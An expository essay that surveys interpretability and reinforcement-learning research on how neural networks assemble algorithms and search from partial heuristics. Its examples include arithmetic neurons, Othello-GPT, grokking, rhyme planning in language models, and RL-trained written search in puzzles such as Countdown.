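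An automated procedure compared the problems that most activated each neuron with the problems that fit each rule, and assigned the rule to the neuron if the overlap was greater than 60%. It classified 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation. This figure is less impressive because the researchers had drawn up the list of rule types by looking at the neurons' activity. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) gives some independent support. It applies the same classification to problems written as symbols, text and code, and finds that the neurons' rules mostly agree across the three, though less for division.

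### How weak votes pick out 158

No single rule has to identify the answer to 226 − 68. Suppose a network starts with equal weight on every answer from 0 to 1,000, and each neuron multiplies the weight of the answers it supports by ten. The first rule in the table matches the neuron just described. The others are invented, but they resemble the types Nikankin and colleagues found.

| Rules so far | Probability of 158, one neuron per rule | Probability of 158, two neurons per rule |
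|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| The answer is between 150 and 180 | 0.8% | 2.5% |
| Both numbers are even, so the answer is even | 1.4% | 4.8% |
| The last digits are 6 and 8, so the answer ends in 8 | 5.4% | 24% |
| The numbers are in the ranges 225–229 and 65–69, so the answer is between 156 and 164 | 32% | 93% |

Only 158 gets support from all four rules. Each new rule or extra neuron raises the probability of 158, so training can reward adding them one at a time. Unlike the parts of a search, a new rule can help even when most of the others are missing.

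The example also shows why damaging one rule may do little harm. With two neurons per rule, removing the evenness rule lowers the probability of 158 only from 93% to 90%, because any number ending in 8 is even. Removing the last-digit rule lowers it to 19%. When Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on problems that fit the rule fell by 29% on average, from about 95%, and fell less on other problems. Switching off neurons from several rules that fit the same problem did much more damage than switching off the same number from rules that didn't fit it.

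They also compared 50 problems that the model got right with 50 that it got wrong. The problems it got wrong had more matching neurons on average, so a shortage of rules didn't cause the errors. But those neurons gave the correct answer slightly less total support. More training could reduce such errors by adjusting how strongly the neurons support each answer, without introducing a new method.

### Local rules in Othello

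In Othello, a player captures a line of opposing pieces by trapping it between two of their own. Othello-GPT, a transformer with 25 million parameters, learned to predict legal moves from records of random games. Over 99% of the moves it predicts are legal, and linear probes can recover the board state from its internal activity.

In 2024, researchers posted an interim study of how the network works out the state of the board, and they found rules that apply only in particular places. For example, one neuron responds when a player has just moved to A4 and there are pieces on B4 and C4. It pushes the network's internal board towards showing B4, C4 and D4 as that player's pieces. The neuron doesn't respond to the same arrangement elsewhere on the board. It sometimes responds when it shouldn't, and later layers then correct the mistake.

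Other neurons detect arrangements that make a particular move legal. There are 1,036 of these arrangements, and just three layers contain very accurate detectors for 75.2% of them. The researchers' best guess was that the network is just a bag of independent heuristics, although they couldn't rule out a compact algorithm working alongside these heuristics.

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) later found that the rules explain only part of the network. The researchers fitted a small decision tree to each neuron, and the trees described 913 of the 2,048 neurons in one layer fairly well. They also switched off the neurons that matched a given arrangement. For squares away from the centre, this reduced the probability of the legal move to below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of positions with that arrangement, compared with 0.8% of control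 positions. The neurons have the effect their rules predict, but the network can usually produce the move in other ways.

Othello-GPT may rely on local rules because its design leaves it little alternative. Readers of the 2024 study pointed out that updating the board one move at a time can take up to 60 steps, while the network has only eight layers. It cannot reuse the finished board from an earlier move, because a layer can read only what earlier layers have computed. It also has to learn a rule separately for each part of the board, unlike the Sokoban agents, which apply the same weights to every square. Othello-GPT's reliance on local rules is therefore weak evidence that training would fail to find a general algorithm in a network better suited to one.

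### Coarse cues for comparing lengths

To decide whether 110 cm is longer than 1.2 m, a model has to combine numbers with units. One exact method adds the differences between their logarithms:

log₁₀(110/1.2) + log₁₀(0.01/1) ≈ 1.96 − 2 = −0.04

The result is negative, so 1.2 m is longer. A cruder method is to weigh two cues against each other, the larger number (110) and the larger unit (the metre).

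Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, found that seven language models were much less accurate at comparing two quantities when they were close. They fitted simple formulas to the models' preferences. For one model comparing metric lengths within a factor of about 1.6 of each other, the exact difference between the lengths explained only 2% of the variation in its preferences. A formula that used only which number and which unit was larger explained 76%.

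Sasaki and colleagues also altered the model's internal activity. Changing the parts that matched the difference in numbers and the difference in units shifted its answers more reliably than changing the parts that matched the two total lengths. This suggests that the model compares numbers with numbers and units with units. It doesn't show that the comparison is crude, because adding the two exact differences also gives the right answer. They caution that their methods don't identify a unique computation, and that heuristics and exact calculation may coexist in the same model.

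In this task, the heuristic could turn into the algorithm by becoming more precise. A model that starts with "the larger unit wins" could learn to distinguish a number twice as large from one a hundred times as large. Each such refinement would correct some errors, and with fine enough distinctions, the weighted cues would amount to the exact method. Sasaki and colleagues examined only fully trained models, so whether training follows this path is unknown.

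### An algorithm that grows beside memorized answers

The clearest record of an algorithm forming comes from a much smaller network. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, where totals wrap round to 0 after 112. For example, 100 + 20 gives 7.

The network represents each number as an angle, combines the two angles, and scores every possible answer c with roughly

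score(c) = Σ_k α_k cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

For each k, the numbers from 0 to 112 go round a circle k times, and α_k is the weight of that circle. The network relies on five circles, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that one circle isn't precise enough to single out the correct answer. On the circle with k = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, almost the same as the correct answer's score of 1. If all five circles count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and the wrong one only about 1.4. So this algorithm also works by adding up imprecise scores, but one short formula describes all of them. Removing any of the five circles from the network's output made its performance much worse, while removing nearly everything else reduced its loss by 70%.

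Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of the possible pairs of numbers. It soon got all of these right but still failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training pairs, it began to answer nearly all the others correctly. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

The algorithm had been forming long before the jump. At each stage of training, the researchers measured the network's performance with only the five circles, and its performance on the training pairs without them. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorized answers and did not use the circles. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, it relied on them more and more, although its loss with nothing removed stayed flat on both training and unfamiliar pairs. It then shed the memorized answers, and its loss on unfamiliar pairs fell suddenly. According to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), noise from the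 memorized answers had been hiding the general algorithm until then.

Weight decay, which penalizes large weights, probably drove the change. By 1,400 passes, the network made almost no errors on the training pairs, so reducing error further could change it little. But the rotation algorithm needed smaller weights than the memorized answers did, so shifting towards it reduced the penalty. Networks trained without weight decay or a similar restraint never switched to the algorithm. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) also describes the process as competition between a memorizing circuit and a generalizing one.

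With enough training data, the delay disappeared and training and test loss fell together, so memorization wasn't a necessary step towards the algorithm. The researchers could make their measurements at earlier checkpoints only after they knew which five circles the finished network used.

### Whether the two accounts of addition conflict

Something similar seems to happen in large language models. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied three models, including two that Nikankin and colleagues had examined, and found that the models represent a number by its position on a line and on circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. For example, the circle with period 10 shows the last digit, and the one with period 2 shows whether the number is odd or even. In GPT-J, middle layers build this representation for the sum, and later layers turn it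 into an answer.

When they replaced the inputs to the most important neurons with values from a formula based on these circles, the model kept about 75% of its original performance. But they couldn't isolate the step that combines the two numbers, and acknowledged that the algorithm could be "one method of an ensemble".

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) connected the circles to individual neurons. In one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, 28 neurons account for most of the layer's contribution to addition. Switching them off lowered accuracy from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the layer's other neurons lowered it only to 86%. The 28 neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each neuron contributes an arrow on its group's circle, and the arrows in a group add up to one that points to the sum's position on that circle. For 18 + 4, the combined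 arrows on the period-10 and period-5 circles both point to 2, which is consistent with 22.

Two of these neurons respond to whether the sum is odd or even. Nikankin and colleagues' method would probably classify them as separate rules, but together they also make up the circle with period 2. When Feucht and colleagues switched off only these two, the model gave more probability to neighbouring answers of the wrong parity, just as it would after losing an evenness rule. The account based on rules and the account based on circles can therefore describe the same neurons, with the first listing what each neuron responds to and the second explaining how the responses fit together.

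A reader of the Othello study made a similar point about computer circuits. A fast adding circuit consists of simple local operations, none of which looks like an algorithm, but the whole circuit is an algorithm because a short description generates all its parts. Researchers can miss such a description if they look at the parts in the wrong way. Modular multiplication seemed to require a messier method than addition until *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) analysed it with a more suitable transform and found that the network was turning multiplication into addition.

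Using the same neurons for different tasks is another sign that a network has learned an algorithm. Llama-3.1-8B uses the same neurons for ordinary addition and for working out which month comes six months after August. It adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. Feucht and colleagues took questions about months that the model got wrong, such as "twenty months after October", and copied the relevant activity into an ordinary addition problem. The model then gave the correct sum 63% of the time, so it could often add correctly even when it failed to convert the result to a month.

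The accounts still partly disagree. Nikankin and colleagues regard the periodic features as only part of a larger mechanism, and they found that about 45% of the important neurons for each operation mattered only for that operation. Kantamneni and Tegmark's description worked less well for division and multiplication than for addition. The accounts are mostly compatible for addition, but it is still unclear how much of the models' other arithmetic follows a short formula.

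### What becomes of the rules

Nikankin and colleagues also examined published checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B, another of their four language models. These ran from training step 23,000, the earliest one they examined that was good at arithmetic, to the end of training at step 143,000. The rules found in the finished model appeared gradually over this period. On average, neurons that kept their rules until the end supplied 79% of the rules' contribution at each checkpoint. Switching off 25 matching neurons per layer reduced accuracy almost to zero at every stage.

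"Arithmetic Without Algorithms" concludes that the bag of heuristics develops steadily during training and doesn't replace an earlier mechanism. The checkpoints are good evidence that the rules persist, at least from step 23,000 onwards. But the model was already good at arithmetic by then, so they can't show how it first learned.

They also can't show whether the rules were turning into an algorithm. Kantamneni and Tegmark found circular representations in the fully trained version of the same model. If its neurons work like those in Llama-3.1-8B, a circular representation developing during training would have looked like an increasing number of rules. To distinguish the two, researchers would have to check whether the neurons' responses fit a common formula better as training went on, which none of these studies did.

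In the modular-addition network, an algorithm clearly replaced memorized answers, not a set of partly general rules. Pythia and Othello-GPT are better examples of rules that last. No study has followed a set of useful rules as they turned into an algorithm, although the way neurons share circles in Llama suggests how it could happen. A neuron for even sums that formed early would help by itself, and neurons that formed later could add detail.

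The input format probably also affects which method a network learns. Nikankin and colleagues caution that models that read numbers one digit at a time might use a different method. *Understanding Addition In Transformers* (Quirke and Barez, 2023) reports that a small transformer trained on digit-by-digit sums learned to process the digits in parallel streams. In *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (Quirke, Neo and Barez, 2024), researchers copied a trained addition network into a larger model and trained that model mostly on subtraction. The larger model used the copied parts for both operations. Training can therefore extend a working algorithm, though here the researchers had inserted it.

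None of these arithmetic methods is search. The modular-addition network scores every possible answer, but only after it has computed the sum, and any network that chooses among fixed outputs scores them all. These cases are therefore evidence about how training assembles algorithms in general.

They do suggest one way search could develop after heuristics have removed most of the error. Unlike the shortcuts in the graph experiments, memorized answers didn't stop a general algorithm from forming, probably because weight decay favoured it. The same could happen with search if it needed smaller weights than the heuristics it replaced. Search won't always meet that condition, since similar penalties seem to have worked against planning in some of Jensen and colleagues' mazes.

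## Planning and search in large language models

A language model can plan in two ways. While it computes the next token, it can represent a word it will write later, much as Leela's network represents future moves. It can also write out an attempt, check it and try something else, because each new token comes from a separate pass that can read everything written so far. Researchers have found only a little planning within single passes. Written reasoning often meets the definition of search used for A*. Experiments on written reasoning test fairly directly whether training can build a search from partly useful pieces.

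### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

In 2025, Anthropic researchers studied how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes rhyming couplets. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected it to settle on a rhyme only at the last word.

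When researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote "a powerful habit" instead. They also injected the feature for either "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. It usually changed the earlier words to fit. After a line about moonlight, for example, injecting "green" produced a line about a meadow. In the poem where they tried the injection at different tokens, it worked only at the line break.

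The researchers found planned words in about half of the poems they examined. In the others, either their tools missed the plan or the model didn't make one.

The model holds "rabbit" and "habit" as candidates at the same time, and one of them determines the line. This is part of a search, but nobody has shown that the model predicts the line each word would lead to and scores the results. It could instead use a heuristic that activates words with the right sound and a suitable meaning, then write towards the most active one.

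The same researchers found that Claude could chain two lookups in one forward pass. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it activated features for Texas and then for Austin. Replacing the Texas features with those for California made it answer Sacramento. A more direct association between Dallas and Austin also contributed to the original answer, so the shortcut operated alongside the longer calculation rather than preventing it from forming, as it had in the star graphs.

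### How common this planning is and how far it reaches

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set two conditions for planning. The model must have an internal representation that causes it to produce a particular later word (forward planning), and that representation must also shape the words leading up to that word (backward planning). *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) also requires that a feature influence the future word, not just encode it.

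Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They measured how a model's activity differed between first lines of couplets with different rhymes, then added that difference at a single token near the end of a first line. Without this change, one model followed a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards words rhyming with "night", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

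To test for backward planning, researchers deleted the first line of a rhyming couplet and the last word of the second, then asked each model to fill in the missing word. All 23 models chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance, so the rest of the second line had already been worded to lead to that rhyme.

Hanna and Ameisen were more doubtful that models plan couplets. When they steered Qwen-3 models towards a new rhyme, the larger ones used it about 40% of the time, but the words before it didn't make the new rhyme any easier to produce. Their test left the first line in place, so a model could look back and find a rhyme however the second line was worded. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, which makes small preparations in the second line's wording easier to detect.

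Those preparations may cover only a few words. In four examples from one Gemma model, Maar and colleagues traced most of the steering effect to two attention heads. These heads usually mattered only near the end of the line. Hanna and Ameisen found that larger models sometimes planned a short phrase such as "in the night", but rarely a whole line.

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) show that being able to predict a coming rhyme from a model's internal activity is weak evidence that the model has planned it. In the largest models of three families, probes at the line break could predict the rhyme fairly well. Replacing the activity there with activity from a different couplet changed the rhyme only in Gemma-3-27B, up to 63% of the time. The other models, including one with 70 billion parameters, continued to use information from the last word of the first line. Steering at that word,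 which worked in all of Maar and colleagues' models, may therefore change information the model uses later rather than a plan it has already made.

Ma and Rui also tested ordinary text. Their probes became less accurate for more distant tokens, and eight tokens ahead they did no better than guessing from word frequency. In couplets, the rhyme was also about eight tokens away on average, but probes at the line break predicted it much better. The models seem to represent distant words mainly when the form of the text requires it.

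These abilities also seem to be separate. Maar and colleagues found that the attention heads carrying rhymes contributed little when the model planned an answer to a question. Hanna and Ameisen likewise describe the planning mechanisms in Qwen-3 as piecemeal, so these findings show no sign of general-purpose search.

### Smaller models with weaker plans

Choosing between "a" and "an" is a simpler task that shows what an incomplete planning mechanism looks like. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to choose the article before it writes "accountant". Hanna and Ameisen compared five Qwen-3 models on sentences like this.

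| Model size (parameters) | When "an" is correct | Features for the planned word |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 to 1.7 billion | Always chooses "a" | Seldom active |
| 4 to 8 billion | Sometimes chooses "an" | Far fewer active when the model fails |
| 14 billion | Chooses "an" more than 80% of the time | Many active whether it succeeds or fails |

The smaller models sometimes failed even when they had computed the answer. In a similar counting task, they could compute that one dog was left but still wrote "there are 1 dog". When Hanna and Ameisen multiplied the activity of the planning features by five in sentences where a model had failed, the model chose "an" much more often. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models therefore had a connection from the planned noun to the article, but it was often too weak to override their tendency to write "a".

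This mechanism could easily form gradually. The feature for "accountant" represents that word in many contexts, so it is already useful for predicting the word. Training then has to connect the feature to the choice between "a" and "an", and each time that connection strengthens, it can correct a few more sentences. However, the comparison is between finished models of different sizes, so it doesn't directly show how the mechanism develops during training.

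Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models learn to plan late because simpler rules reduce the loss first. For instance, predicting "a" rather than "an" is usually right. They also point to next-token prediction, because a model that wrongly predicts "a" in training never has to continue from that mistake. Bachmann and Nagarajan blamed the same training method for the failure on star graphs. In reinforcement learning, a model must continue from its own words, which may reward planning more. Maar and colleagues found stronger planning in models further trained to follow instructions, but that training changes many other things.

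The 2026 studies examined open models with at most 70 billion parameters. The trend with size suggests that larger models may plan more within a forward pass.

### Search written out as text

A language model can search in writing, for example when solving the number puzzle Countdown, in which the player combines given numbers arithmetically to reach a target. Given 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, a model might write that (30 − 25) × 3 × 4 is 60, notice that this is too high, and abandon the attempt. It might then notice that 32 is 8 × 4, which leaves the smaller problem of making 8 from 25, 30 and 3. Since 30 − 25 + 3 is 8, the answer is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

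The text the model writes contains several candidates, the predicted result of each, a comparison with the target, and a choice. Because the text stores intermediate results, the model doesn't have to do all of this in a single pass. For example, one pass can continue a sum and a later one can compare the result with the target. Writing also lets the model repeat a step without relearning it in every layer. However, Saparov and colleagues found that written steps didn't make path-finding on large graphs easy to learn.

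Human writing also contains examples of the intermediate steps. A worked solution may include a check, a correction or a smaller goal, and a model can lower its loss by learning to continue any one of these, even before it has learned the whole search. The 2023 essay on human planning similarly suggests that people may learn to plan largely by copying each other's habits.

### What reinforcement learning did with the pieces

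Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, tested whether having these pieces in advance matters. They looked for four behaviours in models' written solutions:

- checking intermediate results
- backtracking from an approach that fails
- setting subgoals
- working backwards from the target

Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, two base models trained mainly to predict text, learned to play Countdown through reinforcement learning. They were about the same size, started with similarly low scores and went through identical reinforcement learning. After about 30 steps, Qwen started writing longer and more accurate solutions. By step 250 it solved about 60% of puzzles, compared with about 30% for Llama. Before this training, Qwen already showed verification, backtracking, subgoal setting and backward chaining more often than Llama did.

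That comparison alone can't show that the behaviours caused the difference, because the two models differ in many other ways. The researchers therefore trained Llama briefly on example solutions that contained the behaviours, a step they call priming, and then repeated the reinforcement learning. The primed Llama matched or exceeded Qwen. Priming with blank reasoning or with meaningless filler of the same length left it at about 30% to 35%, so the extra text alone wasn't enough.

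In one version, all the example solutions had wrong answers. Llama improved just as much as it did with correct examples, as long as the examples contained the behaviours. So the behaviours only had to produce attempts that sometimes worked, even if they didn't form a successful search at the start. Reinforcement learning could then make the successful attempts more common.

When the examples contained all four behaviours, training increased checking and backtracking and reduced the other two. But when the examples paired backtracking with only one of those other two, that behaviour persisted. So whether training keeps a behaviour can depend on which alternatives the model has.

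This experiment is direct evidence about partial pieces because the researchers added them and then observed the effect on training. Backtracking helped even without deliberate examples of the other three behaviours. But every successful priming set included backtracking, so the experiment doesn't show whether another behaviour, such as checking, would have been enough alone. The models could also already do arithmetic and follow a written argument, so reinforcement learning was combining habits in a capable model, which is easier than building a world model and an evaluator from random weights.

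Gandhi and colleagues also tried teaching Llama the behaviours through more general text. They found that checking and backtracking were rare even in web pages about mathematics. After further training on 8.3 million tokens of mathematical text selected and rewritten to contain the behaviours, Llama again improved about as much as Qwen. A control version of Llama, trained on text with few of the behaviours, improved much less.

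### New procedures or better use of old ones

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning can also create procedures. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) argues that the reasoning in trained models was already available in their base models. One sign is that a base model often catches up when given enough attempts. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 maths problems that a model solved only after training. The base model solved 23.5% of them with one attempt each, and all 29 within 64 attempts.

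Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tried to rebuild trained models from their base models. For each model, they identified between 5 and 15 kinds of reasoning step and found how to induce each kind by changing the base model's activity. The base model then wrote the solution, while the trained model determined when to induce each step. This recovered, on average, about 76% of the improvement from training for models trained by reinforcement learning, but only 11% for models trained to imitate another model's solutions.

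Venhoff and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use steps it already knows, whereas imitation adds new ones. Their result is strong but not conclusive evidence for the claim about reinforcement learning. They chose their changes to the base model so that its next words would match the trained model's, and those changes could have introduced some of what the trained model had learned.

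*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) argues that timing matters a great deal. Reinforcement learning had raised a small Qwen model's accuracy on 120 competition problems from 10% to 19.3%. In a further test, the base model wrote the solutions, but its token was replaced with the trained model's preferred one wherever the two differed. This changed about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the improvement.

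The trained model also wrote "Wait" much more often, usually when it was about to check something. But forcing the base model to write "Wait" at fixed kinds of places lowered its accuracy to 4.5%. A crude form of checking can do harm when the model uses it indiscriminately, as poorly guided search did in the MuZero experiments. Reinforcement learning seems to have taught the model where a pause would help, along with many less obvious word choices.

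With 256 attempts per problem, the base and trained models each solved about 61%, while the combination solved 67.5%. The answers in this competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so some successes may be lucky guesses. Zhang and colleagues caution that the combination's higher score doesn't prove that training created new lines of reasoning.

### Choosing, improving and combining strategies

*Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) used an artificial form of arithmetic with arbitrary symbols in place of the numbers 0 to 10. This gives more control over what a model already knows. Some problems asked for the result of a series of operations, and others gave the result and asked for the starting number. The researchers taught a model to apply the operations in order, to undo them from the end, or to do either. They then trained it with reinforcement learning and tested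 it on problems with six to nine operations.

| Strategies in the examples | Before reinforcement learning | After training on 2–5 operations | After training on 6–9 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working backwards only | 24.5% | 18.4% | 50.8% |
| Working forwards only | 57.0% | 48.0% | 58.3% |
| Both | 47.0% | 60.0% | 95.7% |

The model taught both strategies quickly learned which one suited each kind of problem, mostly within about 40 training steps. It then became better at carrying them out, but only if training included problems harder than those in the examples. Models taught only one strategy never learned the other.

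Krishnamurthy and colleagues also tested whether a model would learn to chain problems, using the answer to one in the next. When the examples included chains of two, reinforcement learning extended the skill to chains of three to five. Without those chains in the examples, reinforcement learning brought no improvement, even though the model could solve the problems separately. They note that another team, using a different task, found that reinforcement learning did teach a model to combine skills.

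Other results suggest that combining skills is often the hard part. In *OMEGA* (2025), models usually learned separate mathematical skills well but failed on problems that needed both. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks also improved the separate skills, while training on separate skills helped less with combined tasks. A search also has to combine its parts, so a network with useful partial heuristics won't necessarily learn to combine them.

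### A task the model could not do at first

The strongest evidence for new procedures comes from Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) in *RL Grokking Recipe*. They based their puzzles on Manufactoria, a game about building factories that sort robots, and invented a programming language for the solutions so that no model could have seen it before. On one family of puzzles, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters failed all 128 attempts at each problem.

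Ordinary reinforcement learning that rewarded only completely correct programs made no progress. Every attempt failed, so the reward did not distinguish better attempts from worse ones. Rewarding the share of tests that a program passed helped at first, but the model still almost never wrote a complete solution. Training then used this partial reward as a warm-up before switching back to the strict one. The model solved less than 1% of puzzles for about 450 steps, and then its success rate rose suddenly to almost 100%.

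A calculation shows why a little early success matters so much. Suppose a solution needs ten steps, each with the same independent chance of being right, and the model attempts each problem 16 times.

| Chance that each step is right | Chance of a complete solution | Problems with at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 1.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% | 37% |
| 80% | 10.7% | 84% |
| 90% | 35% | 99.9% |

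When a model gets each step right only 50% of the time, a reward given only for complete solutions has nothing to reinforce on nearly all problems. Practice on individual steps, or partial credit for them, can improve the model until it solves whole problems often enough to learn from them. Human text and priming can also do this. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, the final procedure was the same under either reward, but the model learned it only after being rewarded for partial progress. Training on graphs with arms of different lengths similarly helped models learn path-finding.

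It's still debatable whether the result was a new procedure or a new combination of familiar programming steps. Sun and colleagues didn't examine the network's internals, so the sudden rise could have followed gradual internal progress. But the result counts against the claim that reinforcement learning can only make a base model's existing successes more frequent.

The two sides are compatible if the outcome depends on how close a model already is to solving the task. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes the current consensus as being that reinforcement learning makes existing successes more reliable and may add new behaviour near the edge of what a model can do. The controlled experiments in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) suggest that preparation helps. With the same amount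 of computing, models given an intermediate stage of training before reinforcement learning did 10.8% better on difficult unfamiliar tasks than models given reinforcement learning alone.

### Whether written search moves into a single pass

If a model practises written search for long enough, it might learn to do some of the steps without writing them. Gandhi and colleagues saw a possible example in Qwen. Earlier in training, the model wrote that a result was too high before trying again. Later, it often listed one attempt after another until it reached the target, without noting that the earlier ones had failed. It was apparently comparing each result with the target in the forward passes between attempts instead of in the text.

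This is limited evidence because the model still wrote out the candidates. At most, it evaluated them internally, and comparing two numbers is a small step. The researchers also didn't look for the comparison in the model's internal activity. What a model writes may not reflect how it calculates. For example, Claude said it had added two numbers by carrying the one, but its internal method was different.

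Reinforcement learning can also lead a model to do more of its work in written steps. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the average solution grew from 3,248 tokens to 6,504. Rewarding correct answers puts little pressure on a model to omit helpful written steps unless answer length is limited.

Leela's network shows that a neural network can learn to approximate an external search in a single forward pass when training rewards this. A language model trained to give the conclusions of its own written reasoning without writing out the reasoning would face a similar task. It would have to fit the useful parts of many passes into one, so it would again face the difficulties of building a search inside a fixed number of layers.
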